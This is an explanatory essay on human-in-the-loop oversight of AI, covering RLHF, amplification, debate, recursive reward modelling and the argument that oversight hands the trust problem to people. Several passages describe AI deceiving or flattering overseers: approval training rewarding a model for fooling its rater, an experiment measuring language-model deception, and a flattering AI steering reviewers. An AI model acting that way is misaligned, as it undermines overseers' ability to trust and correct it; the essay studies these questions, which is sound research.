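# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI, and the argument that it delegates the problem of trust

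## What it means to keep a human in the loop

An AI system has a human in the loop when its training, evaluation or actions depend on a person's judgement. The person may be a paid rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers, an auditor who probes a model before its release, or a user who clicks "approve" before a coding program deletes a file. Many plans for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, rely on such a person at a crucial point. Critics reply that these plans leave open the hard question of why the person's judgement deserves trust, and whether it still would if the AI were better than the person at predicting and optimising.

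The phrase "human in the loop" can mean several things, and whether the criticism succeeds depends a good deal on what the person is there to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight broadly as people monitoring or validating what an automated system does, with the ability to intervene in it or override it. The paper traces the modern phrase to three older traditions.

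In aviation, the human is a pilot who watches the autopilot and takes over when it fails. The job is to prevent harm, and it gets harder the less often the pilot has to do it. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human gives permission. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on command; with a human on the loop, it attacks by itself under an operator who can override it; with a human out of the loop, it needs neither command nor operator. In machine learning, the human supplies data. In active learning, a well-known form of this, a program selects the cases where its predictions are least certain and a person labels them.

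Mitchell and colleagues argue that the three traditions have now converged on the user of an AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out many steps without detailed instructions. The user has to catch the agent's mistakes and authorise its consequential actions, and the developer may use those corrections and approvals to train the next version. The European Union's AI Act draws mainly on the first two traditions. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, guard against their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its outputs.

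### Where human judgement enters

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, locates human judgement at every stage of aligning a modern AI system. People decide which texts a model learns from, and they write or select the example answers it imitates. Raters then compare the model's outputs, and their choices steer further training. Some developers also write principles, such as the "constitution" Anthropic has published for its Claude models, and an AI model can apply these to far more outputs than any staff could read. Auditors test the trained model for dangerous abilities or hidden misbehaviour. Once the system is in use, someone approves or refuses particular actions.

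These people have very unequal influence. A rater spends seconds on one comparison among thousands, so one careless click hardly matters. An error by someone who writes a principle affects every output that the principle governs. A user who approves an action affects only that action, but it could be as serious as wiping a database.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The comparing of outputs has its own training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more of some numerical reward. This works well when a programmer can write the reward down, as with the score in a video game. Nobody has a formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built on earlier work in which a program learns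 the reward from people's choices, and scaled it up to neural networks. Their method has three processes, which run at the same time:

1. The agent, say a simulated robot, acts. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that earns more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or marks the two as impossible to compare.
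3. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predicted rewards to fit all the choices collected so far.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula. Write r(a) for the total reward that the model assigns to clip a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, turning the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other. To fit the rewards, the training algorithm gives the model a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. If a's reward is 1 higher than b's, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks a and 1.31 when the person picks b, so surprising choices change the rewards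 more.

The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward leaves them unchanged. The reward r therefore measures how likely a clip is to win a person's vote, and it reflects the clip's quality only through that vote. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the difference in reward. Random mistakes average out over enough comparisons, but a mistake that most raters make in the same direction raises r for the wrong clip, and the first process then trains the agent to produce more clips like it.

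The method took little human time. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. The experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Developers later applied the method to language models, having people compare written answers instead of clips.

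### Extending a person's reach

RLHF requires only that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, but for some tasks they can't. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a transit system. No single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a proposed plan, and waiting years for the results would make training very slow. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to keep supervision reliable in such cases. Its founding proposals, which date from 2014 to 2018, all keep a person at the centre.

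The earliest proposal for keeping a human in the loop relies on approval. Paul Christiano suggested in 2014 that an AI system might take whichever action its overseer would rate most highly, with no further goal. In approval-based amplification, the overseer also consults a copy of the model while rating the model's answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, sees an advantage in this because people are often better at recognising a good idea than at producing one. He also sees that it directly rewards a model for fooling the overseer, and that people might take a long time to discover that a convincing idea is empty. RLHF has since made training on approval routine, while the amplified version remains mostly theoretical.

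In iterated amplification, a person works with copies of the model instead of rating its answers. To answer the transit question, the person breaks it into smaller ones (which districts lack service? what would a tunnel cost?), gives each to a copy of the model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to give that combined answer directly, and the improved model serves as the helper in the next round. At the start its replies are random and the person does all the work. If things go well, the person with helpers always answers slightly better than the model alone, and the model keeps improving towards that level. The standard for a good answer comes from how the person combines the replies, not from an outside measure, and Christiano and colleagues note that combining them usually involves "both facts and value judgments". They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding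 the distance between two points in a network of 64, and it learned nearly as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, and they concede that the experiments did not show whether people can break down real problems. OpenAI researchers used a related decomposition with human raters in 2021 to summarise whole books, but there is little published evidence that the full loop has become a standard way to train models.

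HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal that amplification approaches. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of other people, each of whom can consult further people, and so on down an enormous tree. Amplification would reach this ideal only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. HCH appeals to Hubinger because the tree contains only humans, so whatever drives its answers ought to come from them. The quality of the answers depends on who those humans are and what instructions they follow, and it is unclear whether a tree of small questions can reproduce a flash of insight. Nobody can build HCH, but people still use it as a standard for judging other proposals.

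*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, describes recursive reward modelling, in which AI agents help people evaluate work. Developers first use human feedback to train agents on tasks that people can judge unaided. Those agents then help people judge a harder task, developers train a new reward model on the assisted judgements, and the cycle repeats. A person who couldn't assess a large computer program alone might manage it with one agent that writes tests and another that explains the code. In 2022 OpenAI applied the idea of assisted evaluation by training models to write critiques that helped people find flaws in summaries.

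In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, so a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone can still tell which side has the better case. The only experiment in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) was a basic one with images of handwritten digits, and the paper called for tests with real people in ordinary language. Debate has remained the most actively researched of these proposals. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed an unrealistic assumption about how much computation the honest side could perform. Work continued with *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

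### Three jobs for one person

The people in all these schemes do up to three jobs. They supply values when they decide what counts as a good result. They check facts when they judge whether a claim is true or a program works. They hold authority when a system needs their permission or when they can stop it. A person may be able to do some of these jobs but not others. A patient facing surgery, for example, knows better than the surgeon how much pain she would accept for another year of life, and she can refuse the operation, but she can't read the scan.

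The human can fail differently in each job. A fact-checker can be plainly wrong, because the proof is either valid or invalid. Someone who supplies values can't be checked against an answer key. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, an outline for a 2026 workshop by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that values depend on context, differ between people and cultures, and change over time. Someone who holds authority can fail by approving things without reading them, even with sound values and ample expertise.

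Authority can also work when the overseer knows very little. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, simulated an agent crossing a grid with patches of lava. At each step the agent either acted or asked, while a simulated overseer either let it proceed or stood ready to intervene. The overseer didn't know where the agent was heading, and its only intervention was a random move that avoided the lava. After both had learned when to ask and when to step in, the agent reached its goal without touching lava. But the overseer could still tell lava from floor, which is a little fact-checking. By design, it could also intervene only when the agent asked, so its authority depended on the agent's readiness to ask.

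RLHF doesn't separate the first two jobs. A rater may prefer answer a because they like its tone or because they believe it is true, but the click doesn't record the reason, and r(a) goes up either way. The distinction between the jobs matters when reading the evidence on human judges, because most of it is about checking facts. If people often pick the wrong answer to a physics question, it doesn't follow that they are unfit to say what they want from physics, or that they should lose the power to switch a machine off. But the jobs aren't wholly independent, since someone who is mistaken about what an action will do may well authorise the wrong one.

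### Trust and reliance, prediction and optimisation

Relying on someone means acting on the expectation that they will perform. Trust adds the belief that they are competent and well disposed. The philosopher Annette Baier separated the two in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) by tying trust to the other person's good will. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

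A developer who has measured how often a group of raters gets arithmetic right can rely on them for arithmetic without having a view about their character. Letting the same raters settle cases that nobody foresaw takes something closer to trust, because they have no track record on such cases. Writers on AI often use "rely" and "trust" loosely. Overman and Bayati, for example, describe a game in which the overseer's "trust" move means only letting the agent proceed.

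The other two terms, prediction power and optimisation power, describe the AI. Cameron Berg's forum post *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* asks what makes people fit to be in the loop. One commenter on the post doubts that keeping a human in the loop would work if AI far surpassed humans in "prediction/optimization power". Prediction power is how well a system foresees outcomes, including what a judge will approve. Optimisation power is how strongly it can search for the options that score highest on a given measure. A weather model has a lot of prediction power but doesn't select among options. A program that generates a million random antenna designs and keeps the best has optimisation power, but doesn't need to forecast anything beyond the score.

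Whether an advanced system could predict well without performing optimisation is an open question. Hubinger discusses a proposal called microscope AI, in which developers train a purely predictive model, check that it performs no optimisation, and study what it has learned without letting it act. He doubts that such a model would be free of optimisation, because a good enough model of the world can answer questions like "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?", and answering them probably requires some search inside the model.

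## The argument that human oversight delegates the problem of trust

In September 2022, Cameron Berg published *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment. Berg, who had studied cognitive science at Yale, asks what makes people "worthy" of being in the loop. He lists HCH, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling among the safety strategies that need a human decision-maker. He claims that such proposals "implicitly presuppose" certain properties of the human mind, which they don't name, and that these properties make us comfortable relying on people to keep AI from doing harm.

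Berg thinks debate shows the assumption especially clearly. We expect the judge of a debate to decide carefully and with the interests of society in mind. We also expect them to notice suspicious behaviour, weigh short-term and long-term consequences, doubt their own conclusions and probably ask for a second opinion. Berg's list of these expectations ends with the word "somehow!", which is about as much explanation as the proposals give. He predicts that we'd be uneasy with a psychopath as judge, and he takes this as a sign that we are counting on prosocial thinking, the moral and cooperative side of human psychology. (He hoped to identify the brain processes behind it and build refined versions of them into AI.)

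Comfort is a poor guide to whether someone deserves trust, though. Bernard Madoff's investors were comfortable with him for decades. Berg's post moves between asking what makes people worthy of the role and what makes us comfortable giving it to them, but a swindler who seems kind can make us comfortable without being worthy. Knowing what makes us comfortable would explain why designers choose a human judge, but it wouldn't show whether they are right to do so.

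A commenter answered that Berg was underrating experience. The commenter argued that a person brings 30 to 50 years of negotiating with other people, being judged by them and caring for them, which is very hard to reproduce. To some extent, the commenter said, the "human in the loop" strategy means that we don't know why we trust some people, but such people exist, so "let's delegate the hard part to them".

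Berg replied that he totally agreed with this statement, taken by itself. His point was that researchers should find out why we trust some people instead of treating the matter as a black box, something that gives answers without showing how it reaches them. He objected only to one possible use of the remark. If the commenter meant our ignorance as a reason not to look for the answer, he thought the reasoning was circular. (Some theorists use the black box deliberately: their proofs about debate treat human judgement as an oracle, which a proof can query but not inspect.)

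The commenter didn't have a better idea than keeping a human in the loop. They were "somewhat pessimistic" about it if AI significantly surpassed people in prediction and optimisation, but still thought it "certainly worth including in the research agenda". Anyone who quotes their harsh line about human oversight as a refutation is therefore claiming more than the commenter did.

### The argument as premises

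Neither Berg nor the commenter set the argument out formally. As a list of premises, it might run like this:

1. A plan with a human in the loop works only if the person's judgement is good enough wherever the plan depends on it.
2. The person's judgement is good enough only if the person has certain properties, such as competence, concern for others and a sense of their own limits.
3. Nobody can say precisely which properties these are or how they produce good judgement.
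4. If nobody can say that, nobody has good grounds to expect good judgement from the people in the loop.
5. So the plan rests on trust without good grounds. It hands the hard part of alignment to people and doesn't explain how they will do it.

Premise 1 is almost a truism, but "good enough" can be a low standard. The overseer in Overman and Bayati's grid only had to tell lava from floor. RLHF can work with careless ratings as long as the raters don't all err in the same direction. Debate is designed to make judging easier by having rival AIs point out each other's mistakes. Designers can therefore answer part of the argument by making the person's task easier, without learning anything new about people.

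The premise also applies better when people check facts than when they supply values. With values, accuracy is less of a concern than whose values they are and whether the person understood the choice.

Premise 2 places the source of good judgement inside the person, as Berg did when he wrote of "algorithmic properties" of the brain. One of his readers pointed instead to those decades of experience. Another wanted humans in the loop because they can handle novel situations, and considered vague prosociality irrelevant. A third suspected that people behave well partly because other people keep them in check. If the third reader is right, good behaviour depends partly on a person's circumstances. A cashier may be honest only because the manager counts the till every evening. Premise 2 still holds if "properties" includes circumstances, but then a designer can improve the circumstances without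 changing the psychology.

The readers' wide disagreement is some evidence for premise 3. Still, psychologists know a good deal about how judgement goes wrong. In their workshop outline, Voudouris and colleagues mention context effects, where an irrelevant third option changes which of two others people prefer; anchoring, where a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it; and satisficing, where people stop searching once they find something acceptable. But they add that researchers have rarely applied this work to people evaluating open-ended text, which is what a chatbot's raters do. Despite what is known about human judgement, it is fair to say that nobody can yet specify what a good overseer needs.

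The argument depends most on premise 4, which infers from the lack of an explanation that there are no grounds for reliance. But grounds for relying on people are always grounds for relying on particular people, so it matters who they are.

### Which humans, and who picks them?

The commenter challenged proponents to say "EXACTLY" how they would select the humans. The commenter presumed they didn't envision a lottery or a median person with a little training, but thought they might have in mind a small committee of academic experts. To compare these three options, suppose an AI system proposes holding back more water in a reservoir each spring, which would help farmers through dry summers but raise the risk of a flood in the town below the dam. Whoever decides whether the AI may carry out this plan has to check a fact (how much the flood risk rises) and make a value judgment (how much added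 risk a better harvest is worth).

A lottery among residents is fair and hard to rig, and over many draws it gives every group its share of seats. It also works well when bad character is rare. If one adult in a hundred would flood the town for a bribe, a panel of eleven has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, and less than one chance in a billion of having a majority of them.

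Majority voting works badly when the panellists share the same ignorance. Suppose the flood estimate contains a subtle error, so that each panellist has only a 40% chance of judging the plan correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than one panellist alone. If each had a 60% chance instead, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows that adding people helps only if each of them is more likely to be right than wrong.

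The commenter asked which traits would be used to identify the median person. Somebody can be average in honesty but far from average in patience. If "median" means falling in the middle third on each of ten independent traits, only about one person in 59,000 qualifies. Real traits are somewhat correlated, so more people would qualify in practice, but whoever picks the traits still decides what kind of person gets the job. The median resident also can't check a flood model. Training might help, but then the people who write the course decide what counts as a mistake, and someone has to choose them.

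A committee of hydrologists could check the model. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But experts who studied in the same departments and use the same software may miss the same things. If they always err together, the committee is right 80% of the time, the same as a single expert. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate and recursive reward modelling have a similar problem, because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

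The experts also have no special standing on questions of value, since studying hydrology doesn't teach them how to weigh harvests against a flooded town. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this. He borrows the framework of principals and agents from economics, in which one party acts on another's behalf. The farmers and the townspeople are different principals, so a committee could serve the farmers well and the town badly without making any factual mistakes.

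The commenter mentioned coherent extrapolated volition as a way to avoid picking a panel. This idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The commenter suspected that anyone who relied on it was handwaving, and it does seem to postpone the difficulty, because someone would still have to judge whether the extrapolation was correct.

Designers also can't simply screen overseers for character. In the thread under Berg's post, a commenter named Viliam compared a psychopath in the loop to a blind person watching the road for a self-driving car. Dagon replied that psychopathy is very hard to test for and isn't the only reason to distrust someone, since designers might also want to exclude religious or cultural "true-believers". Another commenter suggested that a psychopath who knows about the condition and takes extreme care to avoid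 self-serving thinking might make a decent overseer.

It is probably sensible to divide the work, with residents weighing the harvest against the flood, hydrologists checking the model, and an official who answers to the public giving or refusing permission. Public bodies often work roughly like this. The division isn't clean, because the hydrologists have to describe the risk to the residents, who will respond differently to "slightly higher" than to "twice as high" even if both are true. Requiring "a human in the loop" doesn't settle who should fill these roles. That choice is hard but not hopeless, since societies do manage to choose jurors, surgeons and judges.

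### What proponents said about the gap

People who proposed human oversight had seen the problem before Berg wrote about it. DeepMind's 2018 agenda for recursive reward modelling focused on aligning a single AI agent with a single user because its authors considered that the hardest technical part. In an online discussion of the agenda, one of them called the human's own alignment "an obviously important problem". The author wrote that anyone who puts a human in the loop must be confident that the person is aligned, or at least that the person notices when their judgement is unreliable and then asks for help or defers to some fallback. DeepMind's safety researchers were thinking about this problem, but it was outside the paper's scope.

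The critic who raised the matter didn't accept this division. A user's preferences may make sense only in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range the user may have no answers or random ones. An AI system that pursues those preferences may change the world so much that it falls outside the range, and then keep acting on the random answers. A definition of alignment that ignores the user's limits would count this system as aligned, which many people would find unacceptable. So it is hard even to define "aligned to a user" without saying when the user's judgement counts.

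The critic also offered a charitable reading, that researchers don't yet know how to align an agent even with a user they assume to be safe, and that solving this easier problem might give them the tools for the full one. In that case, the critic argued, they should be clear about what remains unsolved, so that alignment doesn't look easier than it is. That seems fair to the 2018 agenda. Scientists often leave problems out of papers, and this does harm only when readers mistake a partial solution for a complete one.

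By 2026 the omission had become a research programme. Voudouris and colleagues, in work that the UK AI Security Institute has published, call the cognitive and social properties of the judgements behind alignment "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, and the reservoir panel could run into every one of them:

- Biased and context-sensitive judgement: the panel may like the plan more because it saw a much worse one first.
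- Plural and contested values: the farmers and the town want different things, and no measurement of the reservoir will settle it.
- Limited attention and throughput: the panel needs an afternoon to read one plan, while the AI can produce a new one every minute.
- Limited counterfactual reasoning: after a spring without a flood, the panel struggles to work out what would have happened in a wetter year, and so whether the plan was safe or lucky.
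- Expertise-limited verification: most panellists can't check the flood model, and if the AI is good enough, the hydrologists can't either.

Overseers with perfect good will would have the same trouble. Berg looked for what makes people well disposed, but four of these bottlenecks concern competence or capacity, and even people with the best intentions can disagree about values. If Voudouris and colleagues are right about where supervision fails, a complete theory of human kindness would leave most of these problems unsolved.

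Their stated aim is to amplify human supervision. This works when the human signal is weak but right on average. It can also amplify systematic errors in the signal, which is a good reason to study the signal first.

### Relying on what nobody can explain

Everyday examples make premise 4 look much weaker. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Police handlers rely on sniffer dogs without a theory of canine smell. In such cases a track record justifies trust, although under premise 4 only an explanation could.

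A track record can establish a judge's reliability with some precision. Suppose a judge has decided 300 cases and got all of them right. A judge who erred 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this, so an error rate above 1% is unlikely. More generally, after n cases without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The calculation requires no information about the judge's brain, upbringing or character.

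An explanation also needs a track record before we can trust it. If neuroscientists claimed to know what makes some people good judges, we would believe them once their theory had picked out the good judges in a series of tests. An explanation can also undermine trust as easily as support it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what alignment should take from evolutionary debunking arguments, which challenge the justification of our values by appealing to their evolutionary origins. If people favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors survive, that explains the preference but gives us no reason to think it right. So even a full answer to Berg's question might not show that people are worthy of the role.

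Institutions offer another way around the premise. A bank can employ cashiers without a theory of honesty because it counts the tills, requires two signatures on large transfers and reports thieves to the police. Voudouris and colleagues credit "social norms and institutional structures" with making it tolerably safe to delegate to human agents. The forum post *Keep humans in the loop* argues more broadly that systems full of people have some protection against coordination failures, in which perverse incentives make a whole society miserable although no individual wants that. It predicts that technological development would drift away from human welfare if people lost their place in the system. On this view, having many people in a system makes it safer even if nobody can vouch for any one of them.

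This is a good answer to laziness, bribery and malice in an overseer, but a weaker one to honest error. An auditor can catch a dishonest cashier by counting the money, but if nobody can check the flood model, a second person who signs off on it is also guessing. Voudouris and colleagues mention institutions to point out that the norms and structures that restrain human agents don't restrain AI systems. An institution may therefore hold the overseer to account and still have little control over the system that the overseer is watching.

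Every rival plan also needs somebody to judge it. Berg, for example, wanted to copy the motives behind altruism into AI and leave out envy, but a person would have to tell the two apart and test whether the copy worked. If another AI system does the judging, someone has to have judged that system. So the argument gives no reason to prefer a plan without people in it. But the gap is still a weakness, even if every plan shares it.

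Premise 4 is therefore false as written. People can have good grounds for relying on a judge whose good judgement nobody can explain, and for much everyday oversight they do. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that, without an explanation, nobody has good grounds to expect good judgement in cases unlike those in the judge's track record.

### Where a track record runs out

The 3/n rule assumes that new cases come from the same pool as the old ones. Suppose that a fraction q of a judge's future cases are of a new kind. On the familiar cases, 300 correct decisions still support an error rate below 1%. On the new ones the rate could be anything up to 100%, so the record supports only an overall error rate below

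(1 − q) × 1% + q × 100%.

If one case in twenty is new, the limit rises from 1% to about 6%. If all the cases are new, the limit is 100%, and the record supports no conclusion about them.

Every case differs from earlier ones in some way, and the difficulty is telling which differences matter. A mercury thermometer may have a perfect record in London and fail in a Siberian winter, because mercury freezes at about −39°C. Someone who knows how the thermometer works can predict this, but someone who knows only its record can't. An explanation of how a human judge works could likewise show how far the judge's record extends. This is the most persuasive part of Berg's case against the black box. His main disagreement with someone content with track records is over how closely the future work of overseers will resemble what people have already judged well.

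Explanations can also be incomplete. In the early 1980s, about a decade after Vane's discovery, American health officials warned parents against giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox because of a link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver. Vane's account of how aspirin works hadn't predicted the link, which epidemiologists found by comparing cases.

For people who oversee AI, the most serious difference may be that nobody can check how often their judgements are right, whereas a surgeon finds out whether the patient recovered. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on "fuzzy" alignment research tasks, which are hard to supervise. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they measure proxies, such as a model's honesty in tests, and then have to judge what the results imply.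 A reviewer could approve 300 of these judgements without ever learning how many were right. Those approvals would look like a long track record, but they would be evidence only of what the reviewer tends to approve.

The records that do exist are biased because an experimenter can score a judge only on questions that somebody can answer. Those are often better understood than the questions for which people most want an AI's help. Applying a score of 99% to the harder questions assumes that accuracy declines gradually with difficulty rather than suddenly collapsing. Experimenters can narrow the gap by choosing questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, which puts the judge in something like the position of a person overseeing a more capable AI.

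The overseer may change too. A commenter on *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* asked whether human decency stays stable only because people live among others of roughly equal power. Berg replied that he hadn't yet given the question much thought. If the commenter is right, decades of decent behaviour among equals are weak evidence of how someone would behave with authority over a very powerful system. Voudouris and colleagues ask how interacting with AI changes people's values. If it changes them much, an overseer's record from before the interaction is a less reliable guide to their later judgement.

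The reader who valued people for handling novel situations could point out that coping with the unfamiliar is part of the human record, but much of that record consists of mistakes that people corrected afterwards. Engineers wrote safety codes for steam boilers after many boilers had exploded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that developers may not be able to correct alignment mistakes this way, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead them to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone catches the error, possibly with catastrophic results. The paper concludes that AI systems doing alignment research must perform reliably the first time. Anyone who has to approve their work on human judgement alone must also meet that standard, without having had a chance to practise.

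## Attempts to explain why people can be trusted

An explanation of good judgement would be most useful for cases unlike any the judge has decided before, because a track record doesn't cover them. Researchers have looked for one in the brain, in social pressures, and in the mathematics of belief.

### Copying the brain's prosocial algorithms

In *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, Berg proposed that researchers search the neuroscience of social behaviour for mathematical models of how people come to help, share and make moral judgements, then pick out the most important algorithms. Berg thought that if developers could build these algorithms into AI, doing so might even remove the need for a human in the loop.

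Berg thinks the core of these algorithms is innate, because young children and even chimpanzees help others who are struggling with a task. The commenter who had stressed decades of social experience objected that nobody proposes children or chimpanzees as AI supervisors. Berg thought a person's social history mostly fine-tunes this core.

Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, took a middle position in a comment on Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021). He wrote that motives come from both algorithms and life experience, and that both will be hard or impossible to match exactly in an AI. If he is right, a theory of the innate core can't by itself explain why someone becomes a good judge. An honest auditor and an embezzler, for example, may well have been born with much the same drives.

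People can see that their own moral reasoning is short-sighted or biased, and Berg thinks this ability may be the most important one to describe precisely. It is close to what the DeepMind researcher wanted from overseers, who should notice when their judgement is unreliable. But the best-known mathematical models of social preference deal with how people divide money, which is much simpler.

### A model of fairness, in dollars

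The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published one of these models in 1999. They assume that people want money but also dislike inequality. If a person has x dollars and somebody else has y, the person's utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much the person minds having less than the other person, and β how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

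In the ultimatum game, Ann proposes how to split $10 with Ben, and both get nothing if he refuses. If Ben's α is 1, an offer of $3 is worth 3 − 1 × (7 − 3) = −1 to him, so he refuses it. An offer of $4 is worth 4 − 1 × (6 − 4) = 2, so he accepts. Ann's β determines whether she would share equally even if Ben had no say. If it is 0.6, she would, because an even split is worth 5 to her and keeping $8 is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4. If it is 0.4, keeping $8 is worth 5.6, and she will keep as much as Ben lets her.

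This explains why people turn down free money when the offer is insulting, and why some share when nobody can make them. It also raises a problem for Berg, who wanted to copy altruism and leave out envy. In the model, that means keeping β and setting α to zero. But then Ben accepts a single cent, and a selfish Ann has no reason to offer him more. Berg did suspect that many prosocial algorithms are double-edged, and wrote that someone who can truly love a neighbour may also have to be able to hate the neighbour's killer.

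As an account of a good overseer, the model is thin. Take an overseer whose β is 0.6, like the generous Ann, and who starts out level with a resident. An AI system offers him $100 to approve a plan that will cost the resident L dollars. Approving it changes his utility by

100 − 0.6 × (100 + L),

which is positive whenever L is below about $67. For $1,000 he would let the resident lose up to about $667. Guilt of this kind has a price, and a richer briber can buy more harm. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for larger groups averages the differences across everyone else, which makes matters worse. If there are 1,000 residents, $100 is enough to make the same overseer let one of them lose $50,000.

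Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain laboratory games, not corruption. Their formula bases utility only on who ends up with what, so it leaves out promises, duties and honesty, which presumably matter to most officials. Even in the laboratory, people care about more than the final split. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2003 that 44% of people refused an 8–2 split when the proposer could have offered 5–5, but only 9% refused it when the alternative was 10–0. The formula predicts the same answer in both cases because the split is the same.

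The formula doesn't cover competence either. A well-meaning overseer with a β of 0.9 will still approve a plan that causes a flood if they misread the flood model.

### A test on language models

Berg later helped test a mechanism resembling empathy in AI, based on an idea from neuroscience. When people see someone in pain, their brain activity partly overlaps with the activity their own pain produces, and the overlap seems to be greater in unusually altruistic people. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu, Berg and colleagues tried to create a similar overlap in language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model or someone else wanted something, and fine-tuned the models to make their internal activity on the two prompts more alike.

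In the main test, a burglar wants to steal one of two objects, and the model must tell him which room to enter. The experimenters counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to the cheaper object. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) gave deceptive answers 73.6% of the time before the fine-tuning and 17.2% after. For models with 27 and 78 billion parameters, the rate fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% respectively. The fine-tuning reduced general performance little or not at all.

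These effects are large, but the task is very simple. A model can also stop deceiving the burglar without caring about anyone. If the fine-tuning only blurs the distinction between "the room I would choose" and "the room he should choose", the model names the room with the valuable object in both cases. Honesty is also not enough to make someone a good guardian, since a person who told burglars where to find the jewellery would be honest too. The experiment shows that developers can reduce one kind of deception by training on internal activity, but it is weak evidence about what makes human overseers trustworthy.

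### Sympathy, approval and pride

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes tries to describe the innate core. He proposes a drive called Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself. It makes people want to be liked, and it produces pride because people can imagine how someone they admire would see them. Two further drives reverse these for enemies, making people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. Byrnes would leave those two drives out of an AI.

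Byrnes doesn't think sympathy alone would make a powerful AI safe. An AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Wanting approval counteracts this, because it leads people to take pride in following norms and respecting what others want. But people can also win approval by seeming honest, and Byrnes suspects this is easier to learn than honesty. He has more hope for a person (or AI) who hates being confused, comes to admire people who seek the truth, and then takes pride in being one of them. He recognises this in himself, though he is still unsure about parts of the mechanism and says his ideas need much more scrutiny.

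If Byrnes is roughly right, there are different kinds of good will, and which kind a reviewer has matters a great deal for oversight. A flattering AI could easily steer a reviewer who mainly wants approval. A reviewer who takes pride in being right would probably resist flattery better, but might still fall for a clever argument. Byrnes thinks people often do. He points out that experts disagree about alignment plans all the time, so some must have found incorrect plans convincing.

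### Whether decency depends on equal power

When a commenter named Joe asked about equal power, Berg compared it to strategies for repeated games, such as "generous tit for tat", in which cooperating is a mistake when conditions are unforgiving to "suckers". Another commenter expected Berg's approach to fail on this point, citing how people treat animals that aren't pets. Someone replied that researchers could train agents with very different amounts of computing power together and see whether their prosocial behaviour lasts.

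Experiments with money give Joe some support. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 40% of the money on average. When researchers take away the other person's right to refuse, the average gift falls to roughly 28%. So people are more generous when the other person can retaliate, but many still give something otherwise.

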